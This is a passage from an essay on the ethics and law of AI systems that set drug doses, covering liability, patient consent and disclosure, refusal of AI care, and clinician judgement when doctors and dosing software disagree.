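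At level 2, the clinician is still easy to hold liable because supervising the system is officially her job. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that buys an accurate AI and asks physicians only to check its output. Checking is quick, so the clinic gives each physician more patients, and the physicians soon approve nearly everything. A court can divide liability among several defendants, but Giorgetti and colleagues worry that the physician's share would exceed her real part in the decision, making her a liability sink.

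At level 3, no clinician approves or watches each dose, so a negligence claim against the doctor has to concern something else she did, such as choosing an unsuitable patient or ignoring an alarm. The patient who lost two fingers would probably have better claims against the manufacturer, for a pump that couldn't detect a misplaced sensor, and against the hospital, for buying it without proper checks. American hospitals already have to review the competence of doctors they admit to their staff. A court might extend that duty to software, though it probably wouldn't require the hospital to supervise each dose.

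In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval by the strictest route blocks patients' ordinary state-law claims that a device is unsafe. Most AI devices have reached the market by an easier route, which doesn't give their makers this protection. But if a pump had the strictest approval and ran without supervision, an injured patient might have no strong claim against either the manufacturer or a clinician.

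At level 4, a patient harmed by a dose has no clinician to sue for it, unless one chose the wrong patient at the start. Etkin and Joralemon argue that when an AI advises patients directly, its developer can't rely on a doctor to pass on warnings, so the developer owes the patient the warning. LaRocco and colleagues discuss H.R. 238, a bill in Congress that would allow an AI to qualify as a prescriber. If an AI were the prescriber, a harmed patient would have to sue the company that ran it or held its licence.

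A clinician who signs a prescription can remain liable for it even when software does nearly all the work. Suppose a company's AI prepares 500 repeat prescriptions a day and one physician signs them all. In an eight-hour day, she has about 58 seconds for each. The system is working at close to level 3, but a court would see a licensed prescriber who approved the dose. Medical Economics (2025) reports that contracts between vendors and hospitals may also settle who pays long before a case reaches court. One prescriber surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

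Clinicians could become liable for harm involving an AI they have never used. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of its answers. If such changes are common enough to be foreseeable, a court might decide that a careful doctor would have asked about AI use before prescribing. Etkin and Joralemon recommend asking a short question about it at the start of an appointment.

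### European and American law in late 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs inside a pump or on a remote server. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business. Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The older rules still cover earlier products, so a pump sold in November 2026 will fall under them even if it injures somebody in 2028.

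Patients still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the patient has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that comes from a later update under its control. This matters for dosing software, which may behave differently a year after the hospital bought it.

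Manufacturers can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A moral responsibility gap is also most plausible when a defect was undiscoverable. The makers of the noradrenaline pump couldn't use this defence for the misplaced sensor, because nurses already knew about the problem.

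In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims against European doctors and hospitals therefore still depend on each country's law.

The EU's AI Act is a safety law and doesn't determine who must compensate a harmed patient. Giorgetti and colleagues think its requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems could still affect liability because it assigns the physician a supervisory role. The EU has postponed this requirement until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

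In the United States, the most relevant recent rulings concern chatbots. Etkin and Joralemon describe *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court decided in May 2025 that a chatbot could count as a product in a claim about defective design. The case settled in January 2026 before an appeal court reviewed the decision. A wrongful-death case against OpenAI, filed in August 2025, uses similar arguments. Neither case is about a prescribed dose, and the *Garcia* ruling only allowed the claim to proceed. The cases still weaken the argument that software can't be a product, particularly when people use it without a doctor's involvement.

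State AI laws offer patients limited help. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers health care, but its duty of care concerns algorithmic discrimination. A patient who received the wrong dose for reasons other than discrimination would need another basis for a claim.

### Strict liability, no-fault schemes and insurance

One remedy is to make developers strictly liable for harm from their dosing systems. They can change the software and see errors across many hospitals, while a patient can hardly investigate whether an algorithm was carelessly designed. But if strict liability covers only defects, courts must still decide what counts as one. If a system harms 0.5% of patients and doctors would have harmed 2%, a court that compared the two might find no defect. If the court instead asked whether a better design would have avoided the particular injury, the patient with the misplaced sensor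 would have a good case.

Developers could instead be liable for every injury their system causes, even if the system isn't defective. This would help patients, but it could discourage hospitals from using a safer system. Suppose clinicians injure 100 patients a year and an AI would injure 40, with each injury costing $100,000. If only 20 of the 100 patients can prove negligence, the hospital pays $2 million. The AI's developer would pay $4 million and pass that cost on in the price. The AI would look more expensive to the hospital despite preventing 60 injuries, because its developer would be liable for every injury, while the hospital is liable only for injuries caused by proven negligence.

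A no-fault scheme could apply the same rule to both. New Zealand's accident scheme compensates people for many injuries from medical treatment regardless of who was to blame, and in return mostly prevents them from suing for compensation. Under a similar scheme, the patient who lost two fingers wouldn't have to choose whether to accuse the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer. Staff would also have less reason to hide what happened.

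The scheme's administrators would still have to decide whether the noradrenaline caused the injury, because septic shock can itself destroy fingers. If every manufacturer paid the same contribution, the scheme could also weaken their incentive to make pumps safer. Charging each manufacturer according to the injuries its system causes would preserve some of it. The hospital would still owe the patient an explanation.

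With compulsory insurance, a patient who wins a case against a small company can be paid even if the company has no money left. Some companies already insure themselves voluntarily, including Digital Diagnostics, which carries malpractice insurance for its autonomous test for diabetic eye disease and accepts liability for injuries from it. Insurers may also refuse to cover a badly tested system, which would warn hospitals about it.

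Liability insurance pays only if somebody is liable, so it can't replace a decision about who that should be. It is also harder to price for software than for doctors, because one doctor's mistake usually injures one patient, while a faulty update could give thousands of people the wrong dose of insulin on the same night. An insurer would probably limit how much it would pay for such an event, leaving the state or the patients to bear the rest.

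## What must patients be told, and what may they refuse?

A doctor who uses software to help choose a dose doesn't always have to tell the patient. If the software changes doses without a clinician's review, the patient should know about it and how to stop it. Patients may refuse to let an AI dose them, but a hospital doesn't always owe them an equally effective human alternative.

### What valid consent requires

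Consent permits a clinician to do something to a patient that would otherwise be wrong, such as running a drug into a vein. Schiff and Borenstein (2019), in *How Should Clinicians Communicate With Patients About the Roles of Artificially Intelligent Team Members?*, quote the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, who says consent is valid when a competent patient receives appropriate information and makes a voluntary choice. The patient therefore needs the capacity to weigh the options and the freedom to say no, and must also understand the information. Someone who has read an accurate leaflet about an insulin app but still believes that a nurse checks every new dose hasn't agreed to what will happen.

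Doctors cannot tell a patient everything, so the law requires them to disclose what is material, meaning what matters to the patient's decision. American states judge materiality differently, according to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*. Some require doctors to disclose what a reasonable physician would disclose, and others what a reasonable patient would want to know. Kiener (2020) argues in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks* that the need to disclose a risk depends on how bad and how likely the harm is, and on who the patient is. A concert pianist, for example, has more reason than most people to ask about damage to the hands.

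When an AI sets doses repeatedly, the patient needs to know the risk over the whole treatment. An insulin loop that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes about 105,000 adjustments a year. If each one had a one-in-a-million chance of causing dangerously low glucose, the patient would have about a 10% chance of at least one such episode that year. A leaflet that gave only the risk per adjustment would badly mislead patients, even though it would be accurate.

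Kiener notes that prescribing a drug doesn't normally require consent the way surgery does, because only interference with the patient's body requires it. The doctor must still warn the patient about the drug's risks. On this view, an app that tells patients how much to inject requires a warning, while a hospital pump requires consent. In practice, the patient needs much the same information in both cases.

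### What the patient agrees to at each level

| Level | What the patient agrees to | What they most need to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dose that a clinician has chosen or confirmed | The drug's benefits and risks |
| 2 | A machine that changes the dose while a clinician watches | Who is watching, and whether they can take over |
| 3 | A policy that will set many doses nobody has seen yet | The target, the dose limits, and how quickly somebody will answer an alarm |
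| 4 | The same kind of policy without human backup | That nobody will step in, and why this is acceptable |

A patient can't consent to each dose at level 3, because nobody knows in advance what the doses will be. Patients already consent to general anaesthetics on similar terms. They accept many adjustments they will never see, and trust the anaesthetist to respond sensibly if something unexpected happens. With a level 3 pump, no clinician makes the changes, so the patient needs to know more about the limits.

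Patients on the d-Nav app can refuse any dose, but few could say whether 34 units of insulin would be better than 30. They are more likely to notice a dose that is far higher or lower than last week's.

### Should a doctor mention a suggested dose?

Most of the published argument about disclosure concerns level 1. Supporters often start from what patients say they want. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Stanford Health Policy, 2025) cites surveys in which 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 13,806 patients in 43 countries. About 58% had a favourable view of AI in health care, but 73% wanted physicians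 to lead decisions, and 70% preferred an AI that could explain itself, even if this made it slightly less accurate.

People's comfort with AI also depends on the task. Kusterbeck reports that in a survey of 600 Florida adults, most were comfortable with AI scheduling their appointments but less comfortable with it recommending their treatment. People may answer differently about "AI" in general than about the insulin pump they wear.

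Some patients don't want to know whether their doctor uses AI. One man interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said, "If a plumber comes to my house, I don't ask what tool he uses." Another wanted his doctor to tell him, so that he would know AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

Kiener bases his case on risk. In one of his examples, a program recommends a higher dose of some drug for patients with asthma, because it assumes that they take a second drug that neutralises the side effects. Most of them do, but the dose could badly harm one who doesn't. If the program is opaque, neither the doctor nor the developer may notice the assumption. Kiener thinks that doctors should disclose this kind of mismatch, along with the risks of bias and cyberattack, when the harm is serious and likely enough. (He also thinks that patients who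 validly consent take on the risk of the AI's bias, though the prescribers surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues gave patients the least responsibility despite their consent.)

American law usually doesn't require doctors to tell patients that they used AI. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) compares a program's advice with other influences on a doctor's judgement that courts don't expect doctors to list, such as vague memories of lectures, journal articles and the last 30 patients. Cohen sees a better case for a legal duty if the patient asks, if the program is especially opaque or has an outsized role in the decision, or if the hospital uses it to save money rather than to improve care. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke also finds no general duty in most cases, and says that case law is limited.

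A patient who sues must also show that the undisclosed risk caused the harm, that they or a sensible person in their position would have decided differently if told, and that no exception such as an emergency applied. The patient who lost two fingers would probably fail, since the doctors were treating an emergency and few people in septic shock would refuse noradrenaline because software was choosing the rate.

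In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?*, Hatherley (2024) argues that there is no moral duty to disclose either. He applies Cohen's comparison to DreaMed Advisor, the insulin program that did as well as specialists in the ADVICE4U trial. The program is designed to achieve good glucose control, which can mean more episodes of low glucose. A textbook could recommend the same trade-off, and nobody thinks that a doctor must tell patients which textbook she read. Hatherley also denies that patients' preferences can settle what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might change their decisions on learning that their doctor was gay, but the doctor would have no duty to tell them.

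That example shows that information isn't material just because patients want it. The software may still be material, since it affects the dose and the doctor's sexuality doesn't. The textbook comparison is better, provided the doctor reads the program's suggestion as critically as she would read a book. Hatherley has also argued the opposite in his thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2025), where he says that clinicians must disclose AI treatment recommendations, partly so that patients can refuse them.

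Even if doctors have no duty to volunteer that they used AI, they shouldn't lie about it. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* says that clinicians should answer truthfully, but that patients may not ask because they don't realize AI could be involved. Telling patients about every AI tool isn't a good solution. In the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Michelle Mello and colleagues warn that this could overwhelm patients and erode their trust.

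Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu therefore proposed a framework with two factors, which Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* summarises and criticises. The factors are the risk that the tool could cause physical harm and how far patients can act on the information. Under this framework, clinicians should seek consent if both are high and notify patients if only one is high, but need not mention the tool if both are low. An insulin app at home would need consent. A noradrenaline pump for someone in septic shock would need notification, because the risk is high but the patient can do little with the information. A program that only warns pharmacists about tenfold errors would need neither.

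This is a sensible way to decide what to tell patients, but hospitals could exploit the second factor. How far patients can act on what they are told depends partly on whether the hospital offers an alternative, so a hospital that removed the alternative would have to tell them less.

### When nobody reviews the dose

Hatherley limits his argument to software that supports a clinician's decision and doesn't keep learning after release. His textbook comparison fails at level 3, because a textbook can't change an infusion rate while the doctor is out of the room. The plumber comparison fails too, because a customer who doesn't care which spanner the plumber uses may still want to know that he plans to leave a machine running unattended in the kitchen.

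Cohen also considers a comparison with substitute surgeons, which fits level 3 better. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient in New Jersey had asked for a particular surgeon to remove his kidney stones, but two of the surgeon's colleagues operated instead. The court held that a patient has the right to know who will operate. By analogy, a patient who believes that a doctor is setting the dose should be told if software is doing it. The analogy has limits, because the case was about surgery and some states require informed consent only for surgery or other invasive procedures.

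Cohen thinks the comparison becomes stronger as doctors adopt an AI's recommendations more automatically, so it can apply even at level 1. If doctors merely click "accept" on each recommended insulin dose, their patients are getting level 3 treatment without knowing it.

Kiener's argument from risk is also stronger when nobody reviews the dose, because no clinician can notice a mismatch. Susannah Rose and Devora Shapiro, whose framework Kusterbeck describes, think that patients must be told about an AI that makes decisions separately from humans, and must give informed consent, before it is used. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends a consent process that explicitly covers what the AI may do by itself.

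Some people argue that doctors should disclose their use of opaque software because they can't explain its reasoning to patients. Hatherley replies that doctors still can't explain the reasoning after disclosing the software. This is as true at level 4 as at level 1, so higher autonomy does not strengthen the argument for disclosure.

### Disclosure doesn't excuse a poor system

A patient's consent can justify exposing them to a risk, but it doesn't justify using an unsafe pump. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, argue that a health system must establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair before asking which decisions belong to the patient. If a hospital knows that its noradrenaline pump gives too much when somebody lowers the bed, it should fix the pump or stop using it. A warning on the consent form would make a sick patient responsible for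 a fault they can't assess or prevent.

An unproven system is different from one known to be poor. Researchers may ask patients to join a trial of an unproven pump because there is real uncertainty about whether it works well, and the trial could resolve it. The patients should know they are in a trial, and an ethics committee should have checked that the risks are reasonable.

Hatherley also worries that hospitals and developers could use disclosure to avoid responsibility for harm. This is a good reason to say that consent doesn't waive the right to complain about a badly tested system, but a weak reason to keep patients uninformed.

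### Disclosure laws in late 2026

New laws in some places require disclosure, though not always where it matters most for dosing. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, it requires disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, while Italy's Law 132 of 2025 requires it whenever AI is used in the patient's care. Article 50(1) would cover a chatbot that discusses insulin with a patient, but apparently not a pump that sets the noradrenaline rate without interacting with the patient, although the pump could do far more harm.

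In the United States, disclosure rules vary by state. Since January 2026, Texas has required health care providers to tell patients about AI used in their treatment by the day the treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. California requires a notice on clinical messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed the message. The line between level 1 and level 3 similarly depends on human review.

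Laws on refusal are less developed. European data protection law restricts some decisions made solely by automated means, but *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* finds that neither European Union nor Council of Europe law explicitly gives patients a right against automated *medical* decisions. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* describes a proposed European charter that would create this right.

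### Standing consent

From level 3 upward, patients have to consent once, in advance, to a series of doses that nobody will approve individually. This standing consent should have limits, because nobody can foresee everything that might happen.

Elena, a hypothetical patient with type 2 diabetes, agrees to let an app change her background insulin dose once a week by up to 20%. She starts at 20 units. If the app raises the dose by the maximum each week, she will be taking 24 units after one week and about 41 after four, so a limit that sounds cautious allows her dose to double in a month. Her consent should therefore also cover the total change, for example by requiring a clinician's review before the dose goes above 30 units.

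Standing consent should also expire on a fixed date, perhaps after six months, so that somebody asks whether Elena still wants the arrangement. Events such as pregnancy, failing kidneys or a course of steroids should end it sooner, because they change the risks she agreed to. The app may not detect these events, so she needs a list of what to report.

Elena can withdraw her consent at any time, but the insulin she has already injected will keep working for hours. She will also need a new dose. If the app has raised her dose from 20 units to 34, returning to the last dose her clinic chose could send her glucose far too high. The clinic should agree in advance who will set her dose when she stops using the app, and how soon.

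Withdrawal of consent is more urgent with noradrenaline. A patient who objects to the software may still want the drug, so a nurse has to take over control of the infusion rate before the software stops. A hospital without staff who can run the pump by hand can't honour a withdrawal safely, and should say so before treatment starts.

The software may also change after the patient has agreed to it. A security fix needs no new consent. But suppose an update lowers Elena's glucose target, which prevents some long-term complications but raises her yearly risk of a severe low from 1% to 2%. That change is material, so she should hear about it before it takes effect. If she doesn't reply, the app could keep her dose steady and alert the clinic. Maintaining the old version for her may not be practical for the company, so she might have to choose between accepting the update and stopping use of the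 app.

Asking patients for new consent after every update would be impractical for a model that changes each week. The American regulator already lets manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance. Patients could similarly consent in advance to updates that improve the model's predictions. That consent would not cover changes to the target, the maximum dose or the rule for calling a clinician.

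### Patients who cannot consent

A patient in septic shock may be confused or unconscious, and the doctor can't wait for permission. The law generally allows urgent treatment in such cases unless the doctor knows that the patient has refused it. The emergency justifies giving noradrenaline, but it doesn't automatically justify letting an AI set the dose. If a nurse is free to adjust the rate, the hospital needs a reason to use the AI instead, such as good evidence that it works at least as well. If no nurse is available and the rate would otherwise go unadjusted, using the AI is much easier to justify.

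An emergency justifies treatment without consent only while it lasts. By the second day, relatives may have arrived or the patient may be awake between doses of sedative. Relatives can say what the patient would have wanted, which may differ from what they themselves would choose. Their legal power varies. In England, doctors normally consult relatives but decide in the patient's best interests, unless the patient has given somebody legal authority to decide. Many American states let the next of kin decide. A patient who recovers should be told that an AI set some of the doses, even if it is too late to change anything.

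Patients having planned surgery are easier to inform, because the anaesthetist can explain a closed loop beforehand. Kenneth Iserson, an emergency physician quoted by Kusterbeck, thinks the general treatment consent form can usually cover AI, as long as clinicians are ready to discuss it further. This is practical, but Spector-Bagdady and London point out that patients rarely read or understand these forms and often have to accept them to get care. If a pump will run without supervision, a short conversation would inform the patient better than another paragraph on the form.

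Very low glucose causes confusion, so a patient whose loop has given too much insulin may lose the capacity to override it. Elena's agreement should name a person who knows how to stop the system and treat low glucose.

### Refusing the AI

A competent patient can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* says it is less clear whether patients can accept the treatment but refuse AI analysis at some stage of it.

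According to Hatherley, Ploug and Holm (2020) defend a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. The weak version of this right covers only planning that an AI does alone, while the strong version also covers planning in which an AI assists. They base the right on patients' freedom to act on rational concerns about the future of society, such as the fear that AI will come to outmatch physicians or that a few companies will monopolise treatment planning.

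Hatherley objects that this would allow patients to refuse far too much. For example, people have rational concerns about how insurers manage health care, but they can't demand treatment from a hospital that has nothing to do with insurers. He adds that running parallel services with and without AI would be expensive. Both objections apply to the strong version. The weak version starts to matter at level 3, where a patient who refuses to let a machine dose them unsupervised can appeal to the ordinary right to decide what happens to their body, rather than to a theory about the future of society.

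What a hospital must offer patients who refuse AI is harder to settle. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) distinguish a patient's claim not to have AI used in their care from a claim on the staff and money needed to provide an alternative. They consider the first claim much stronger, and argue that a refusal does not always oblige a hospital to keep a complete service without AI. Yet *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* points out that a right to refuse is meaningful only if the patient has a clinically reasonable alternative.

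Suppose a diabetes clinic has 400 patients on an insulin app, and 40 refuse it. If a nurse needs 15 minutes to review each of them, weekly reviews would take 10 hours a week, and monthly reviews about two and a half. The clinic could reasonably offer monthly reviews and tell these patients that they are slower. A patient who refuses may get far fewer adjustments, but the clinic shouldn't exaggerate what they would lose, because trials of such apps have had mixed results.

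Doctors owe the same honesty to a patient who refuses a noradrenaline loop. Manual control would probably keep the patient's blood pressure in range less of the time, but nobody has shown that it would make them more likely to die or keep them in intensive care longer. If later trials found a large benefit from the loop, the patient could still refuse it, but doctors would have to explain clearly what refusing would mean.

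Clinicians should also find out what the patient objects to, as Temsah and colleagues recommend. Some patients fear that a company will misuse their records, and others fear that nobody tested the software on people like them. A patient who mainly objects to an unsupervised machine might accept the same software at level 1, where a clinician confirms each dose. That would often be much easier for the clinic than working without the software.

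### Patients who built their own insulin loops

Some patients have wanted their devices to act with more autonomy than regulators had approved. In the mid-2010s, people with type 1 diabetes began publishing free software that turned a glucose sensor and an insulin pump into a closed loop. Others used it to build systems they couldn't yet buy. They accepted the risks of an unapproved system because the alternative was adjusting their insulin themselves, day and night.

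In *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, Burnside and colleagues (2022) tested one of these systems in a randomised trial of 97 people aged 7 to 70. The control group used a pump and a sensor without the automation. Over 24 weeks, time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the open-source loop and fell from 58% to 55% in the control group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8). Nobody in either group had severe low glucose or diabetic ketoacidosis.

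The trial is good evidence that the software can work, but it didn't compare the loop with commercial ones. It also can't show how safe a loop is when somebody builds it at home, perhaps with an old pump and no research team to call. In 2019 the American regulator warned patients about unauthorised systems after one gave a user so much insulin that they needed medical treatment.

Here the patient chose the system and may understand it better than the doctor does, which reverses their usual roles in consent. These patients had usually read a great deal, so their consent was probably better informed than most. They were also unusually motivated and technically skilled, so their choice is weak evidence of what other patients would want.

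A doctor has no duty to recommend or build an unapproved system, but refusing to discuss it would be a mistake. The patient will probably keep using it and would lose the one clinician who could notice wrong settings. The international consensus statement *Open-source automated insulin delivery* (Braune et al., 2022) advises clinicians to support people who choose these systems. At a minimum, the doctor should explain that no regulator has approved the system, check the glucose data, and make sure the patient has spare insulin and can dose by hand if the loop fails.

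Parents have also built loops for their children. A six-year-old can't judge the risk, so the parents decide. The doctor therefore has more reason to look closely at the system than when an adult has chosen it for themselves. The school needs to know how to switch the loop off. The child should also have a say, and it should grow each year.

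## What happens to the clinician's skill and judgement?

As the AI gains autonomy, clinicians set fewer doses and spend more time checking software and taking over when it fails. A clinician who rejects an AI's dose needs a reason related to the patient, especially if the AI doses better on average. Clinicians may also lose skills they no longer practise, though the best evidence comes from colonoscopy and is mixed.

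A nurse who titrates noradrenaline by hand learns how patients respond to it. With a level 1 tool, she also has to notice when a plausible dose she didn't choose is wrong. When a level 3 pump alerts her, she has to control the blood pressure of a patient she hasn't been following.

### Three conditions for clinical discretion

Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician’s autonomy in the face of AI support*, argue that clinical discretion exists only for the patient's benefit. Unlike a patient, who may refuse treatment for a bad reason, a doctor has no right to be arbitrary. Doctors have discretion because general rules can't cover every patient's circumstances, and a technology that serves patients better may justifiably reduce that discretion. So a doctor can't object to a dosing system merely because it leaves her less to decide.

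Funer and Wiesing set three conditions for a doctor to have real discretion: information about the AI, the competence to combine its advice with other evidence and the patient's wishes, and the freedom to depart from that advice. She needs enough information to judge whether the advice suits the patient, but she doesn't have to understand how the AI reached each recommendation. Medicine already uses treatments that work in trials for reasons nobody fully understands.

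They wrote about software that advises doctors. The table extends their conditions to noradrenaline at every level.

| Level | Information | Competence | Freedom to deviate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The suggested dose, the software's goal and its known weaknesses | Staff still choose doses, so they stay in practice | Real, unless workload or fear of blame makes staff agree |
| 2 | The dose, its recent history and its effect | Staff must spot trouble in a dose they didn't set | Real only if staff have time to watch |
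| 3 | Whatever the screen shows when the alarm sounds | Staff must handle difficult cases with little practice | Formally complete, but perhaps with only minutes to decide |
| 4 | Only what staff learned before starting the pump | Choosing suitable patients | None once the pump is running |

The doctor's freedom to decide is the condition most easily lost without anyone noticing. Funer and Wiesing warn that fear of legal consequences could turn recommendations into "quasi-commands", and that staff shortages could leave no time to review them properly. From level 3 upward, the doctor exercises most of her discretion before the pump starts.

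### When the clinician and the AI disagree

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical disagreement about an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut has a small clot in the lung. The AI recommends a full dose. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no anticoagulant and monitor the patient closely. Guidelines don't settle the question, and the AI generally performs about as well as clinicians.

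The clinician could defer to the AI. Pozzi and colleagues cite Bjerring and Busch, who think a doctor has an epistemic obligation to align her verdict with that of a superior AI, although they worry that this would conflict with patient-centred care. Pozzi and colleagues reply that the AI and Dr Parker have different evidence. The AI can compare the patient with many others, while Dr Parker has heard that the patient is worried about bleeding after bad experiences with anticoagulants.

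Another option is to overrule the AI. Many guidelines require that a human be able to do this, but Pozzi and colleagues complain that the guidelines don't specify when a human should. Overruling a machine can be dangerous too. In 2015, staff at the Alton Towers theme park overrode a rollercoaster's safety system, and five people were seriously injured.

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a third option, the "rule of disagreement", under which a second physician must give an opinion if an AI's diagnosis contradicts the first physician's. If the AI and the physician agree, nothing more is required. Kempt and Nagel argue that two doctors can settle a disagreement by exchanging reasons, but an AI doesn't respond to reasons. A physician who rejects its diagnosis therefore has to justify herself without being able to question the AI.

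The rule needs changes before it can apply to doses. Diagnoses often differ clearly, but 0.10 and 0.11 micrograms of noradrenaline hardly count as a disagreement, so a hospital would have to decide how large a difference requires a second opinion. Second opinions also take time. If a doctor reviews 40 insulin plans a day and disagrees substantially with four, a colleague could discuss all four in 20 minutes. Nobody could do this for a drug adjusted every few minutes. Even for Dr Parker's patient, Pozzi and colleagues think a second opinion could cause a harmful delay, and the second doctor might suggest yet another treatment.

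The rule also works only if the doctor forms her own view first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a blog post about their proposal, Kempt and Nagel admit that a doctor who saw the AI's diagnosis first could work backwards to make her own diagnosis match.

Jongsma and Sand (2022) object in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. The doctor and the AI may have reached the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence. They argue that if every disagreement requires a second opinion, so does every agreement, and the AI would then save no time.

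Agreement can mislead, but it is still evidence if the two judgements are independent. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 90% of the time when choosing between two doses, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. But if a misplaced sensor makes the blood pressure look too low, a nurse and an automated pump will both choose a higher dose of noradrenaline, and their agreement is no evidence that the dose is right. Clinicians should therefore check any measurement that both judgements depend on before relying on agreement.

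Clinicians take comfort from an AI that agrees with them. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of decisions about fluids and blood-pressure drugs, clinicians who agreed with the AI most often saw it as confirming a plan they already had. One said that learning what most clinicians had done "gives me a little reassurance".

Having doctors justify every override in writing takes less work than getting a second opinion, but it could make accepting the AI's dose the easier choice, because only doctors who disagree have to write anything. A hospital could ask for a short reason after large overrides and review a random sample of accepted doses.

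The doctor should start by finding out why the doses differ. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* recommends checking the software's inputs, what it leaves out, its intended use and its objective, then getting a second opinion if the stakes justify it. Asking a language model whether it is sure is a poor substitute for these checks. The paper cites a test of ten models in which asking this, without adding new information about the patient, made their diagnoses less accurate overall.

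Dr Parker might also compromise by prescribing a short course of the anticoagulant, which Pozzi and colleagues consider reasonable. That works here because a short course is a recognised treatment. In other cases, a dose halfway between two defensible ones could be too weak to help and still strong enough to cause side effects.

### When does an override wrong the patient?

The question is harder if the AI doses better than the doctor on average. Funer and Wiesing think the doctor then has no right to ignore the AI. But if she has arguments that its advice isn't best for a particular patient, she may reject it, and sometimes must.

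Dr Parker's case shows which arguments matter. Suppose the AI knows the patient's age, kidney disease and old bleed, and correctly estimates the risks for similar patients. The doctor then learns that the patient had another serious bleed last month while abroad, which isn't in the record. The example uses invented numbers and assumes that no patient has both harms.

| | Serious clot | Serious bleed | Either |
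|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose, on the AI's information | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Monitoring, on the AI's information | 6% | 1% | 7% |
| Full dose, given the recent bleed | 1% | 12% | 13% |
| Monitoring, given the recent bleed | 6% | 4% | 10% |

If the two harms are equally bad, the full dose is better based on the AI's information, but monitoring is better given the recent bleed that the doctor knows about. She should enter the bleed and see whether the recommendation changes. If the software has nowhere to enter it, she should override the dose; following the AI would wrong the patient.

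Now suppose there was no recent bleed, and Dr Parker rejects the full dose because the patient is old and has kidney disease. The AI has already taken both into account, so she would be raising the risk of serious harm from 4% to 7% for no good reason. That wrongs the patient even if nothing bad happens.

The patient's wishes can justify an override without any new medical fact. If the patient considers a serious bleed *w* times as bad as a serious clot, the full dose scores 1 + 3*w* for harm and monitoring scores 6 + *w*, so monitoring is better when *w* is above 2.5. Dr Parker should explain the risks before concluding that monitoring is better, because a patient frightened by an earlier bleed may not realise how dangerous a clot is.

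Some evidence suggests that AI misses this kind of information. *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* compared ChatGPT's recommendations for 100 cancer patients with those of panels of specialists. The recommendations matched in 76.4% of cases, and the disagreements arose mainly where ChatGPT's didn't account for factors specific to the patient. The study measured agreement, so it doesn't show that the panels were right.

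Clinicians also rely on impressions they can't easily put into words. One professional interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said "Clinical judgement is not just data processing" and described a gut feeling shaped by 20 years of similar patients. Such a feeling may reflect something real that the software can't detect, or the doctor may be remembering a patient who bled last week. The feeling justifies examining the patient again, but it is a weak reason to reject the dose of an AI with a better record. Unnecessary overrides are a real concern, since the doctors in the simulation at Imperial College rejected 29% of safe doses.

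### Does using AI weaken clinicians' skills?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, which was about colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI for spotting growths in the bowel. The AI was on for some days and off for others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the doctors later did without it.

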